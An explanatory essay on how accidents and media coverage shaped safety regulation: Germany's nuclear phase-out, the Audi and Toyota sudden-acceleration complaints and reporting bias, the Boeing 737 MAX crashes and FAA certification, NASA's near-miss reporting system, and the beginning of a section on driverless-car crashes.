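On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off power to its cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre and met waves of similar height, but it stood on higher ground behind a taller sea wall and shut down safely. Japan nevertheless suspended all its reactors. Germany, where a tsunami like that was hardly possible, closed eight of its 17 reactors within months and promised to close the rest by 2022.

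In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a model on hourly power plant records to predict how much each plant would run under given conditions. They then simulated the electricity system with the closed reactors still working. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the nuclear output, at a cost to society of €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mainly through deaths from air pollution. This was well below the figure of about $12 billion a year that Jarvis and colleagues had given in 2019, when the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), included 1,100 extra deaths annually.

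Germany had already planned to abandon nuclear power before a new government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, so Fukushima restored and accelerated an old policy. Some of the measured harm would therefore have happened anyway, but later. The cost also depends on how much money the researchers assign to each death, and it shrinks as wind and solar power replace coal. Because Europe limits carbon emissions, not every extra ton from German coal adds a ton overall, but this affects only the climate part of the cost, which is the smaller part.

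The main argument for Germany's reactor closures is that they removed the risk of an accident. An accident might cost €200 billion, roughly the Japanese government's estimate for Fukushima. At that figure, the closures would have had to remove a 1.5 to 4 percent annual chance of an accident to justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. Makarin and colleagues put the chance of core damage in older American reactors at one in 20,000 a year, or 0.04 percent for eight reactors combined. The historical rate is higher, with three major accidents in about 14,500 reactor-years by 2011, but it still implies an annual chance of less than 0.2 percent for eight reactors. Germany could justify the closures on safety grounds only by assuming a far more destructive accident or much more dangerous reactors.

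### American licensing up to 2026

In February 2012 the NRC approved construction of two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the first it had approved since 1978. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, cast the only vote against because the licence did not require the owners to make safety changes prompted by Fukushima. The reactors began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than twice the original estimate of $14 billion. The owners of two similar reactors in South Carolina spent billions of dollars on them before abandoning them in 2017.

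Policy has since shifted towards approving reactors faster. Congress passed a law in 2024 to speed up licensing, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. In March 2026 the agency authorised TerraPower to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming.

The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island ran until September 2019, when its owner closed it because it could not compete with cheap natural gas. In 2024 the owner, Constellation, agreed to sell the reactor's output to Microsoft for 20 years. It plans to restart the reactor in 2027 as the Crane Clean Energy Center.

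## Audi, 1986, and Toyota, 2009–2010: complaints that followed the news

When drivers say that a car sped up on its own, investigators often find nothing to measure, so they rely heavily on owners' complaints. Owners complain more when the problem is in the news. NHTSA, the regulator that had investigated the Pinto, faced this difficulty with the Audi 5000 in the 1980s and with Toyota in 2009 and 2010. In most of the crashes that investigators could check, the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. But Toyota's cars also had two real defects, one of which killed people.

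### "Out of Control"

American owners of the Audi 5000, a German executive car, reported that it lurched forward or backward when they shifted out of park. Multinational Monitor (1987), a magazine critical of large companies, put the toll at 1,500 accidents, more than 400 injuries and seven deaths.

On 23 November 1986 *60 Minutes* ran a segment on the Audi 5000 called "Out of Control". Ed Bradley interviewed tearful drivers who swore they had been pressing the brake. One was a mother whose car had killed her six-year-old son. The Truth About Cars' *The Audi 5000 Intended Unintended Acceleration Debacle* (2010), an article hostile to the programme, points out that the police report on her crash said her foot had slipped from the brake to the accelerator.

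The segment also showed an Audi lurching forward with nobody at the wheel. An expert had drilled a hole in the transmission and run a hose to it from a canister of compressed air on the passenger-side floor, but viewers saw neither the hole nor the canister. Such a demonstration can show what happens when someone creates a fault, but it isn't evidence that the fault occurs in ordinary cars.

Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 in 1984 to 23,000 in 1988, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audi Safety Probe Ended* (1989).

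### The wrong pedal

NHTSA asked engineers at a federal research centre why Audi owners complained so often. The National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* describes their reasoning. Many drivers said that the car surged and the brakes failed at the same time. The throttle and the brakes are separate systems, and the engineers could find no combination of faults that would cause both problems at once and leave no trace. A driver who mistook the accelerator for the brake would have the same experience, and pressing harder would make the car go faster.

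*An Examination of Sudden Acceleration* (Pollard and Sussman, 1989) extended the research to other makes. Their team spent months exposing cruise control units to heat, cold and electrical interference, and found only momentary malfunctions. In July 1989 NHTSA closed its Audi investigation, attributing the problem mainly to "drivers' unknowingly stepping on the accelerator instead of the brake pedal". Belt (2025) still disputes this conclusion in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*.

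The finding did not explain why Audi drivers made this mistake more often than others. In October 1988, NHTSA calculated 556 complaints for every 100,000 Audi 5000s, compared with 28 for the average car. Publicity had raised the Audi figure, since the broadcast had aired nearly two years earlier. But Audi's importer had already recalled the car in 1982 and 1983 to change the pedals, which suggests that the problem was partly real. The engineers noticed that the seat and pedals were arranged differently from those in comparable American cars, and that many of the drivers were new to the Audi. A faulty idle-speed control also made the engine surge slightly, which may have startled some drivers into pressing the wrong pedal.

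In January 1987, two months after the broadcast, Audi began recalling about 250,000 cars to fit a shift lock, which keeps the car in park until the driver presses the brake. Other manufacturers adopted the lock over the following years, although no federal rule required it. The National Academies credit it with substantially fewer reports of cars surging in car parks and driveways. Fading publicity may explain some of the drop, but the lock could only have helped drivers whose feet were not on the brake. A 1998 case also points to pedal error. A Minneapolis police officer pressed the wrong pedal in a cruiser whose shift lock had stopped working properly because of an add-on device that flashed the brake lights.

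The broadcast therefore helped spread a fix for a cause that the drivers on the programme had denied. Congress later required the lock in cars built from September 2010, mainly to stop children from shifting parked cars into gear.

The Audi case may also have made officials too sceptical. Allan Kam, a former NHTSA enforcement lawyer, said in an article quoted by ProPublica that investigators treated the 1989 report as "the gold standard" and developed a bias against complaints of sudden acceleration.

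### A stuck pedal and a recorded call

On 28 August 2009 an off-duty California highway patrol officer was driving his wife, daughter and brother-in-law through Santee, near San Diego, in a Lexus ES 350, a Toyota luxury model that a dealer had lent him. The car sped out of control at very high speed. The brother-in-law phoned emergency services, said the accelerator was stuck and they had no brakes, and told the others to pray. The car crashed and all four died. Broadcasters played the recording of the call across the country.

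A rubber floor mat caused the crash. NHTSA's *Technical Assessment of Toyota Electronic Throttle Control (ETC) Systems* (2011) reports that the mat was made for a larger Lexus and was too long for this car. Investigators found the accelerator pedal melted onto it. Three days earlier, the mat had trapped the pedal while another customer was driving the car, but he freed the pedal.

The caller was probably right about the brakes. Brakes can normally overpower an engine, but most petrol cars use suction from the engine to multiply the force of the driver's foot. An engine at full throttle produces little suction, so the stored suction runs out after a few presses of the pedal, and long braking at high speed overheats the pads. To turn off the engine, the driver would have had to hold down the start button, and he may not have known this because the car was borrowed.

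NHTSA had known for two years that floor mats could trap the accelerator pedal. In July 2007 a trapped pedal caused a crash in San Jose, killing the driver of another car, and Toyota then recalled 55,000 mats. After the Santee crash, NHTSA decided that the shape of the pedal was also to blame. NHTSA (2010) lists what followed. On 5 October 2009 Toyota recalled 3.8 million vehicles to change the pedals. In November it wrongly said that NHTSA had found no defect, and apologised after the agency corrected it in public. On 21 January 2010 it recalled 2.3 million vehicles for a second fault, friction that could make the pedal stick. Five days later it stopped selling eight models, and the next day it added 1.1 million vehicles to the floor mat recall. NHTSA could confidently link only one owner's complaint to the sticking pedal, though others may have involved it.

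Congressional committees held seven hearings over the next four months. Several witnesses suspected the electronic throttle. In older cars, a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine. In newer ones, including Camrys from the 2002 model year, sensors in the pedal send a signal to a computer, which opens the valve with a motor. David Gilbert, a professor at Southern Illinois University, testified that he had made Toyotas accelerate by introducing electrical faults. ABC News covered his work but had to replace a shot of a rev counter because its crew had filmed it in a parked car.

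### Complaints month by month

NHTSA's engineers reviewed the complaints the agency received between January 2000 and 5 March 2010 and found 3,054 that alleged unintended acceleration in Toyotas. Of these, 71 percent arrived after Toyota announced the October 2009 recall, and 43 percent arrived in February and early March 2010.

| Period | In the news | Toyota acceleration complaints |
|---|---|---|
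| January 2000 to September 2009 | A NHTSA investigation in 2004, the 2007 mat recall and the Santee crash | about 890, or 8 a month |
| October 2009 to January 2010 | Two pedal recalls and the halt in sales | about 850, or 210 a month |
| February to 5 March 2010 | The first hearings | about 1,300 in five weeks |

Although the average for the first period was low, complaints jumped in March 2004, after NHTSA announced on 7 March that it was investigating electronic throttles in Camrys and similar models and the press reported it widely. Some of the complaints were about models that had no electronic throttle. Petitioners asked for further investigations in 2005, 2006, 2008 and 2009, each time citing the large number of complaints. Each round of coverage brought in more complaints, which made the case for the next petition look stronger. This resembles Kuran and Sunstein's availability cascade,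 with some of the repetition coming through a government database.

The surge of 2010 came mainly from changes in how owners reported incidents. Over the previous decade, owners filed 64 percent of complaints within a month of the incident. In early 2010, only 42 percent of acceleration complaints were filed that soon, and 26 percent concerned incidents more than a year old. Complaints about other manufacturers' cars, and about unrelated faults, rose too. NHTSA received about 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and more than 65,000 in 2010.

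Reports of deaths followed the same pattern. In the almost ten years before the October recall, NHTSA had received 11 complaints about fatal crashes that might have involved unintended acceleration in Toyotas. It received 39 more in the next five months, half of them about crashes more than two years old. In May 2010 CBS News reported that unintended acceleration in Toyotas had killed 89 people, a number that came from these complaints. By the end of the year NHTSA had 75 complaints covering 93 deaths, but only 21 contained a specific allegation of unintended acceleration. Police suspected drink or drugs in 12 of the crashes, and a medical emergency may have caused 11. NHTSA confirmed a fault in the car in only one of the 75, the Santee crash. It also confirmed a fault in the San Jose crash, which nobody had filed a complaint about.

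### The arithmetic of reporting

Reporting bias is a gap between the number of incidents reported and the number that happened, caused by who notices, who reports and what is in the news. The number of complaints in a month is roughly

complaints = cars on the road × incidents per car × share of incidents reported.

An official who knows only the number of complaints and the number of cars cannot work out the incident rate, because the share of incidents that people report is also unknown.

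Suppose a defect in one car model causes 100 incidents every month. At first 2 percent of affected owners complain, so the regulator receives 2 complaints a month. Then a crash makes the news, and 40 percent of owners with a new incident complain, which makes 40. Over the previous two years, 98 incidents a month went unreported, or 2,352 in all. If a tenth of those owners now report their older incidents, they add 235 complaints. The monthly total rises from 2 to 275 with no change in the defect.

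| | Incidents | Share reported | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month before the news | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| New incidents in the month after it | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Unreported incidents from the past two years | 2,352 | 10% | 235 |

Comparisons between models are just as unreliable. Suppose a rival model is equally common and has ten times as many incidents, 1,000 a month, but has never been in the news. If its owners report 2 percent of them, they file 20 complaints a month. The car in the headlines gets twice as many from new incidents alone, even though it has a tenth as many incidents.

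NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) suggests that owners may report a larger share of incidents after news coverage because they learn that a complaints system exists, decide that a problem they had dismissed as trivial was important, or hope for money. News can also change how drivers explain an event, so that someone who would have blamed their own pedal error blames the car.

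Complaints can still be useful to regulators. NHTSA opened the 2007 floor mat investigation after only five, because they described an unusual event, a car that kept racing after the driver had intentionally sped up. It then wrote to more than 1,800 owners of the 2007 Lexus ES 350. About 600 replied, and 35 said that the mat had interfered with the pedal. Even if none of the other owners had had that problem, the rate among those contacted would be about 2 percent. Owners who had trouble may have been more likely to reply, but the survey still gives a minimum rate, which a count of complaints cannot.

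### Was it the electronics?

NHTSA asked NASA to examine the throttle system because members of Congress doubted that NHTSA had the expertise. NASA's engineers focused on the 2005 Camry. They examined more than 280,000 lines of software and tested parts to failure. They also took six cars whose owners had complained and exposed them to strong electromagnetic interference, which made some engines slow down or stall but made none race.

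They did find weaknesses. In one pedal, a tiny hair of tin had grown between two electrical contacts and caused a short circuit, which could make the car jerk when the driver pressed the accelerator. They also confirmed that two faults together, like those Gilbert had created, could in theory open the throttle without setting off a warning. But the faults would have to fall within a narrow range of electrical resistance and happen in the right order. Combinations that didn't meet these conditions should be much more common and leave warning codes in the car's computer, but repair records contained few such codes.

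NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large surges owners described, but added that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood was much less careful. "The jury is back, the verdict is in," he said, according to IEEE Spectrum.

Quality Control Systems Corporation's *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA's Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011) found a serious flaw in one of NASA's arguments. NASA had compared 305 complaints of severe acceleration in Camrys with 249 repairs to the pedal circuits over the same mileage. It reasoned that if double faults in the circuits were causing the acceleration, single faults should be far more common, so repairs should greatly outnumber complaints. But nobody knew what share of either kind of event had been reported. By NASA's logic, the case against the electronics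 would have looked stronger if fewer owners had complained. The firm had an interest in the outcome, since lawyers suing Toyota had paid for its earlier study, *Electronic Throttle Control Systems in Toyota Consumer Complaints to NHTSA* (2010). Its objection is still sound, because reporting bias makes complaint counts poor evidence either for or against a car.

Crash recorders provide much better evidence than complaints. In 2010 NHTSA inspected 58 crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It set aside 18 that had no usable recording or did not look like unintended acceleration. A floor mat had caused one of the other 40. In 29 of the remaining 39, the driver never touched the brake, and in six more the driver braked only in the last second or so. Twenty-four of the 39 drivers were 65 or older. The recorders took the accelerator reading from the system under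 suspicion but the brake reading from a separate switch.

Jean Bookout, one of the lawyers' clients in that 2010 study, took the question of the electronics to court. Her 2005 Camry had sped off an exit ramp in Oklahoma in September 2007, leaving long skid marks. She was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The car's recorder, like those in other 2005 Camrys, stored no data from before the crash.

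At the trial in October 2013, Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent a long time reviewing Toyota's code, testified for the plaintiffs. He said a single corrupted bit in the computer's memory could stop the program task that set the throttle, leaving the valve open, and that the safety checks could miss the failure. He also said the memory lacked the error correction NASA had believed it had. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation, and Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

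Barr's testimony weakens NASA's conclusion about the software. The National Academies had also noted that every task in the code shared one large block of memory, a design that prevented NASA from using some automated checks. However, Barr showed how a failure could happen, and the jury had to decide only whether one had more likely than not happened in a single crash. A random memory fault fits the wider pattern badly. It should happen mostly on the open road, where cars spend most of their running time, and affect drivers of all ages equally. But 69 percent of the complaints that gave enough detail, across all makes, involved cars that were stationary or moving at under 15 miles an hour.

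The electronics may have contributed by making the pedals harder to tell apart. NHTSA's testers found that the accelerator in the 2002 Camry felt somewhat like the brake. Camrys with electronic throttles drew far more complaints than the models just before them, but the 2004 investigation had put the newer cars in the news. NASA found no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's range when the company introduced electronic throttles.

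### What changed, and what stalled

Toyota paid nearly $49 million in civil fines in 2010 for reporting defects late, including the $32.4 million recorded in *Additional Information on Toyota Recalls and Investigations*. In March 2014 it agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation, then the largest penalty of its kind for a car company in the United States. The penalty did not concern the electronics. Toyota admitted misleading the public about the floor mats and the sticking pedals. It had said that the first recall dealt with the root cause while knowing that other models had similar problems, and it had concealed the sticking pedals from NHTSA.

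A 2010 bill would have required brake override, software that cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake and accelerator together, but neither house of Congress passed it. NHTSA proposed standard controls for keyless ignitions in 2011, and mandatory brake override and crash recorders in 2012. It finalized none of the three, and in 2019 it withdrew the recorder proposal because nearly all new cars already had recorders. Toyota and most other manufacturers adopted brake override voluntarily.

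Still, recorded data has made similar disputes easier to settle. In December 2019 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate unintended acceleration in Teslas, about which the agency had 127 complaints. NHTSA refused because the driver had pressed the wrong pedal in every case with data, according to AP.

Brake override would probably have helped the family in Santee, but it does nothing for a driver who presses only the accelerator, a mistake that can be deadlier. In July 2003 an 86-year-old man drove through a street market in Santa Monica, California, killing 10 people and injuring 63, and federal investigators concluded that he had pressed the wrong pedal. Japan, which has many elderly drivers, plans to require that new cars, from September 2028, have a device that limits acceleration when the driver stamps on the accelerator near an obstacle.

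## The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–2020: regulators who acted too late

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people aboard. In both, a faulty sensor made the flight-control software push the nose down until the pilots lost control. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, had much better evidence of a defect than NHTSA had in the Toyota case, where it had to search through thousands of unreliable complaints. Within eight days of the first crash, the FAA had decided that the software needed a redesign, and its engineers soon estimated that the fault would cause about 15 more fatal crashes if it was not fixed. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying, and after the second crash it was among the last major regulators to ground them.

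### A system that relied on one sensor

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit farther forward on the wing, which changes how the plane handles when its nose is high. A wing stalls, or loses lift, if the angle between it and the oncoming air (the angle of attack) becomes too large. Boeing wanted the MAX to feel like older 737s to a pilot close to a stall, so it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, this software automatically swivelled the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

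The MAX has two of these sensors, small vanes on either side of the fuselage, but MCAS took its reading from only one. If that vane gave a false reading, the software could push down the nose of a plane that was climbing normally. Each activation could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and the tail could go just under 5 degrees in that direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to reach the limit. When the pilots corrected the tail's position, the system reset and could activate again.

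Pilots could stop the movement with two cutoff switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals. It was selling the MAX partly by promising airlines they would save millions of dollars because 737 pilots needed little extra training. A spokesman for American Airlines' pilots said his training for the new model was little more than an hour on an iPad.

### Two crashes

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, traced the first crash back to a near miss the day before. A mechanic in Bali had fitted a reconditioned vane to a MAX operated by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the plane's next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the cutoff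 switches. They landed safely, and the captain logged several warning messages but did not mention the switches.

A new crew took off from Jakarta in the same plane on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the plane dived into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people aboard. The two vanes had disagreed by about 20 degrees while the plane was taxiing, so software that compared them could have detected the fault before takeoff.

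On 10 March 2019, an angle-of-attack vane failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX just after it left Addis Ababa. The flight-control software, MCAS, activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people aboard.

### An estimate of 15 more crashes

Eight days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that reminded pilots what to do if the tail moved on its own but did not mention MCAS. A few days later, Boeing described the system to airlines. Within 48 hours, on 12 November, the Seattle Times reported that American pilots had not been told about MCAS, and the next day the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information. Newspapers had identified much of the problem four months before the second crash.

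The reports angered pilots but did not lead any major regulator to ground the plane. At a tense meeting on 27 November, Boeing officials told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix would take perhaps six weeks. They denied that MCAS depended on a single component, because they counted a trained pilot as part of the system.

In a risk estimate completed on 3 December, FAA engineers projected that without a software fix, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. A review board at the agency's Seattle office considered the estimate on 11 December, and the aircraft kept flying. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019.

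A rough calculation shows how officials could have thought they had time. The estimate of 15 crashes among 4,800 aircraft over 30 years works out to one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. Only about 300 MAXs would be flying between December and July, for a total of just under 200 aircraft-years. That implied about a 2 percent chance of another crash before the fix.

The assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to handle the fault was much too optimistic. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to it in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within about four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents but could find no record of telling the FAA. Three crews are known to have faced the fault in service by March 2019. Two crashed, and the third had an extra pilot to help. That is a tiny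 sample, but if half of all crews had failed, the same calculation would have predicted about one more crash before July.

It is not clear how far up the agency the estimate went. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that he was not familiar with the estimate's details, and the agency refused to say who else had known. In February 2019 Bahrami described the Lion Air crash to two committee chairmen as a "one-off". Boeing delivered nearly 150 more MAXs between the two crashes.

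### Three days in March

The Ethiopian plane crashed on a Sunday. On Monday the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data to justify any action. By Tuesday, regulators in China, Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Singapore and several other countries had grounded the MAX, and airlines elsewhere had stopped flying it. Senators from both parties called for the United States to do the same. That evening the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said the agency's review provided "no basis to order grounding the aircraft".

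The next morning Boeing showed Bahrami the flight paths of the two planes overlaid, and they looked alike. Investigators in Ethiopia had also found a part showing that the wing flaps were retracted, and MCAS works only when they are. Bahrami told the committee's staff that he then walked into Elwell's office and said, "we need to ground the fleet". President Trump announced the decision that afternoon, and the order took effect at three o'clock.

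The FAA attributed the decision to this new evidence, and the timing is consistent with that. Political pressure also peaked that morning, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed. Foreign regulators had acted on little more than the similarity between the two crashes, and they were right. Officials who acted before they knew the cause of the TWA Flight 800 crash were wrong, but regulators in March 2019 already had a suspected cause, because investigators had linked MCAS to the first 737 MAX crash, and a grounding is much easier to reverse than a law.

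By then, two of about 390 MAXs had crashed in less than two years of service, or roughly one in 195. The FAA's estimate had implied that about one in 320 would crash over 30 years. By that measure the risk was high, and the coverage, though intense, was not sensational.

### How the FAA approved the aircraft

Four days after the grounding, the Seattle Times published an article by Dominic Gates on how Boeing and the FAA had certified MCAS (text in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Dominic Gates, Steve Miletich, Mike Baker and Lewis Kamb*). The newspaper had sent its findings to both organisations 11 days before publication and before the second crash.

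For years the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying its aircraft, because the agency lacked money and staff. Engineers told Gates that managers had pressed them to hand over more of the work on the MAX, which was nine months behind a rival Airbus. Boeing wrote the safety analysis of MCAS, and Gates found three serious flaws in it:

- It gave the most MCAS could move the tail as 0.6 degrees. Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests, and several FAA engineers learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash.
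- It did not allow for the system resetting and activating again.
- It rated a failure during an extreme manoeuvre as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure must have a probability of less than one in 10 million, so a system that could cause one normally needs at least two sensors.

Fortune (2019) reported the findings the next day, describing them as one of the most detailed accounts yet of the relationship between Boeing and the FAA. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in the Bend Bulletin as *Relaxed FAA oversight at the root of Boeing's 737 Max crisis*, later found that some important FAA officials had known little about MCAS.

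The article's main effect was to direct attention to certification, where the faults lay. It could not have caused the grounding, and Boeing had started on a software fix soon after the first crash. The House committee held five hearings, gathered about 600,000 pages of records and released the results of the 2012 simulator test. Boeing and the FAA said that the approval had followed the rules, which the committee's staff took as proof that the rules were inadequate. The staff wrote for the Democratic majority, but their account rests largely on the companies' and the agency's own documents.

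### The law of 2020, and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, 21 months after the grounding. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change a plane's flight path without a pilot's command, and how that system might fail. The FAA must approve the company employees who act on its behalf, and managers are forbidden to interfere with them. In May 2019 the Seattle Times had reported that Boeing removed one such engineer from the MAX programme after he insisted on stricter tests. The law still lets the FAA delegate work to manufacturers. Like the nuclear rules after Three Mile Island, it mostly addressed causes found in long investigations.

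The FAA let the MAX return to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares readings from both vanes, activates only once for each high one and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. Pilots must also train for the fault in a simulator.

The next serious failure came from a manufacturing error rather than a design flaw. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and investigators found that factory workers had not refitted four bolts. Nobody died, and this time the FAA grounded similar aircraft the next day. A manager at the same Boeing factory had warned in 2018 that tired workers were making mistakes, but the 2020 law mainly addressed design.

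The last two versions of the MAX took much longer to approve. The law barred the FAA from certifying new airliners after December 2022 without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings, which the 737 lacks. Congress then exempted the two remaining models on condition that all MAXs eventually get better angle-of-attack data and a way to silence false alarms. The FAA certified the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026, after Boeing had changed the flight software, the cockpit alerts and an engine de-icing system that could overheat, according to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026). Government inspectors will stay in Boeing's factories. The FAA approved the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to the Associated Press' *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). The deadlines for changing the rest of the fleet run from that approval,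 according to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026).

### Heavy coverage of a safe way to travel

Most plane crashes get far more coverage than the danger of flying justifies. *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2003), by the political scientists Roger Cobb and David Primo, compares TWA Flight 800 with the other transport deaths of the same week in July 1996. The crash killed 230 people and became the year's biggest news story. Road accidents killed 842 people that week, and the national media covered none of them. Fewer than 14,000 people died in American airline disasters from the start of public aviation to 2000, while nearly three times as many died on the roads every year. The book also cites a study by the aviation expert Arnold Barnett, who found that in 1988–89 the New York Times gave plane crashes 8,000 times as much coverage per death as cancer.

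Cobb and Primo say this is partly because passengers give up control once the cabin door closes. Passengers want to know why a plane crashed, because a known cause seems preventable. Crashes also involve victims, mystery and someone to blame, and reporters add vivid details. When an airliner crashed off the Dominican Republic in 1996, at least ten major newspapers described the water as "shark-infested". Days after the Flight 800 crash, 83 percent of regular fliers told pollsters that airlines and the government should spend more on safety, even if fares rose.

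Cobb and Primo warn that crashes are now so rare that officials can learn little about the safety of flying in general from any one of them. They fear that the search for a culprit diverts money from better uses. But they also report that the typical FAA rule costs only about $23,000 for each year of life it saves, which suggests that attention to crashes has often produced good value.

Two crashes in 1996 show why the lesson of a single accident can still matter. In May, a cargo hold fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. Accident investigators had asked for smoke detectors in such holds after a fire on another airliner in 1988, but the FAA had refused because of the cost. It required them after the ValuJet crash. The second crash, TWA Flight 800, was caused by flammable vapour in a fuel tank, and the FAA did not issue a rule to address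 that danger until 2008, long after public alarm had faded.

A crash is most informative when it reveals a fault that other aircraft share, as the ValuJet, Flight 800 and Lion Air crashes did. The general safety of flying did not indicate how safe a new model was when every aircraft of that model had the same defect.

### Learning from near misses

Accidents that change policy have nearly always killed someone. In *Review and Analysis of the Effects of Major Aviation Accidents*, Lagos, Motevalli and colleagues (2006) worked with aviation experts to pick, from 137 airline accidents and incidents between 1988 and 2003, 14 that had led to important changes in American policy, rules or technology. People died in all 14. The experts' selection left out an airliner that lost all four engines in volcanic ash and restarted them without any injuries. Because the 14 were chosen for their consequences,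 the study cannot show how often accidents lead to reform, but it suggests that near misses are easy to overlook.

The United States set up a system for collecting reports of near misses after an accident that one such report could have prevented. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in cloud and turbulence. The crew descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a Virginia mountain about 25 nautical miles from the airport, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Trans World Airlines, Inc., Boeing 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). All 92 people aboard died. The FAA's *Boeing 727-231* lists the crew's decision to descend as the principal error. But the approach chart did not show the height limits clearly, and pilots and controllers understood the wording of the clearance differently.

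Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts how the crew reported the confusing chart through their airline's new anonymous programme. United warned its own pilots and told the FAA, but there was no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

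In May 1975 the FAA announced a national confidential reporting programme. Pilots might not confess mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA paid for the programme and asked NASA to run it. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened on 15 April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can describe any unsafe event, and NASA removes the names before it adds the report to a database. The FAA also agrees not to fine people or suspend their licences for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes, accidents or people with a recent violation on their record.

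By its twentieth anniversary in 1996, the system had processed more than 338,000 reports without revealing who sent them. It had issued over 2,500 alerts, some on matters as small as unclear taxiway signs at one airport, and answered more than 4,800 requests to search its database. It also publishes research and a monthly bulletin, *Callback*, so a warning can now reach every airline. Several proposals for reporting AI incidents use the system as a model.

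Like NHTSA's complaints, these voluntary reports cannot show how common a problem is. In March 1996 airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 reports and controllers sent only 83, a difference that reflects who uses the system more than where errors happen. The promise of immunity also gives people who broke a rule an extra reason to report. NASA does not investigate most reports, and once it has removed the names, nobody can ask the sender questions.

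News coverage can make these weaknesses worse. After the Ethiopian crash, the Dallas Morning News found complaints about the MAX from American pilots in the database. One captain had rightly protested that the manual was badly inadequate. Two others described the nose dropping just after they switched on the autopilot. This sounded like the fault that had caused the crashes, but MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, so something else must have caused those drops.

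## Driverless cars, 2018–2026: Uber, Cruise and Waymo

An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street in 2023. Both companies have since given up building robotaxis. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, carries passengers in 15 American cities. Its cars have killed a cat, passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, but they injure people far less often per mile than human drivers do. Driverless cars in a fleet share a design, as 737 MAX aircraft do, so a fault in one is probably present in many others.

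### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crossing. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car. An operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

Police released footage showing the operator looking away from the road for several seconds before the impact. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, who had courted Uber, cited the video and suspended the company's permission to test in the state. Uber had already halted its tests, and in May it closed its Arizona programme.

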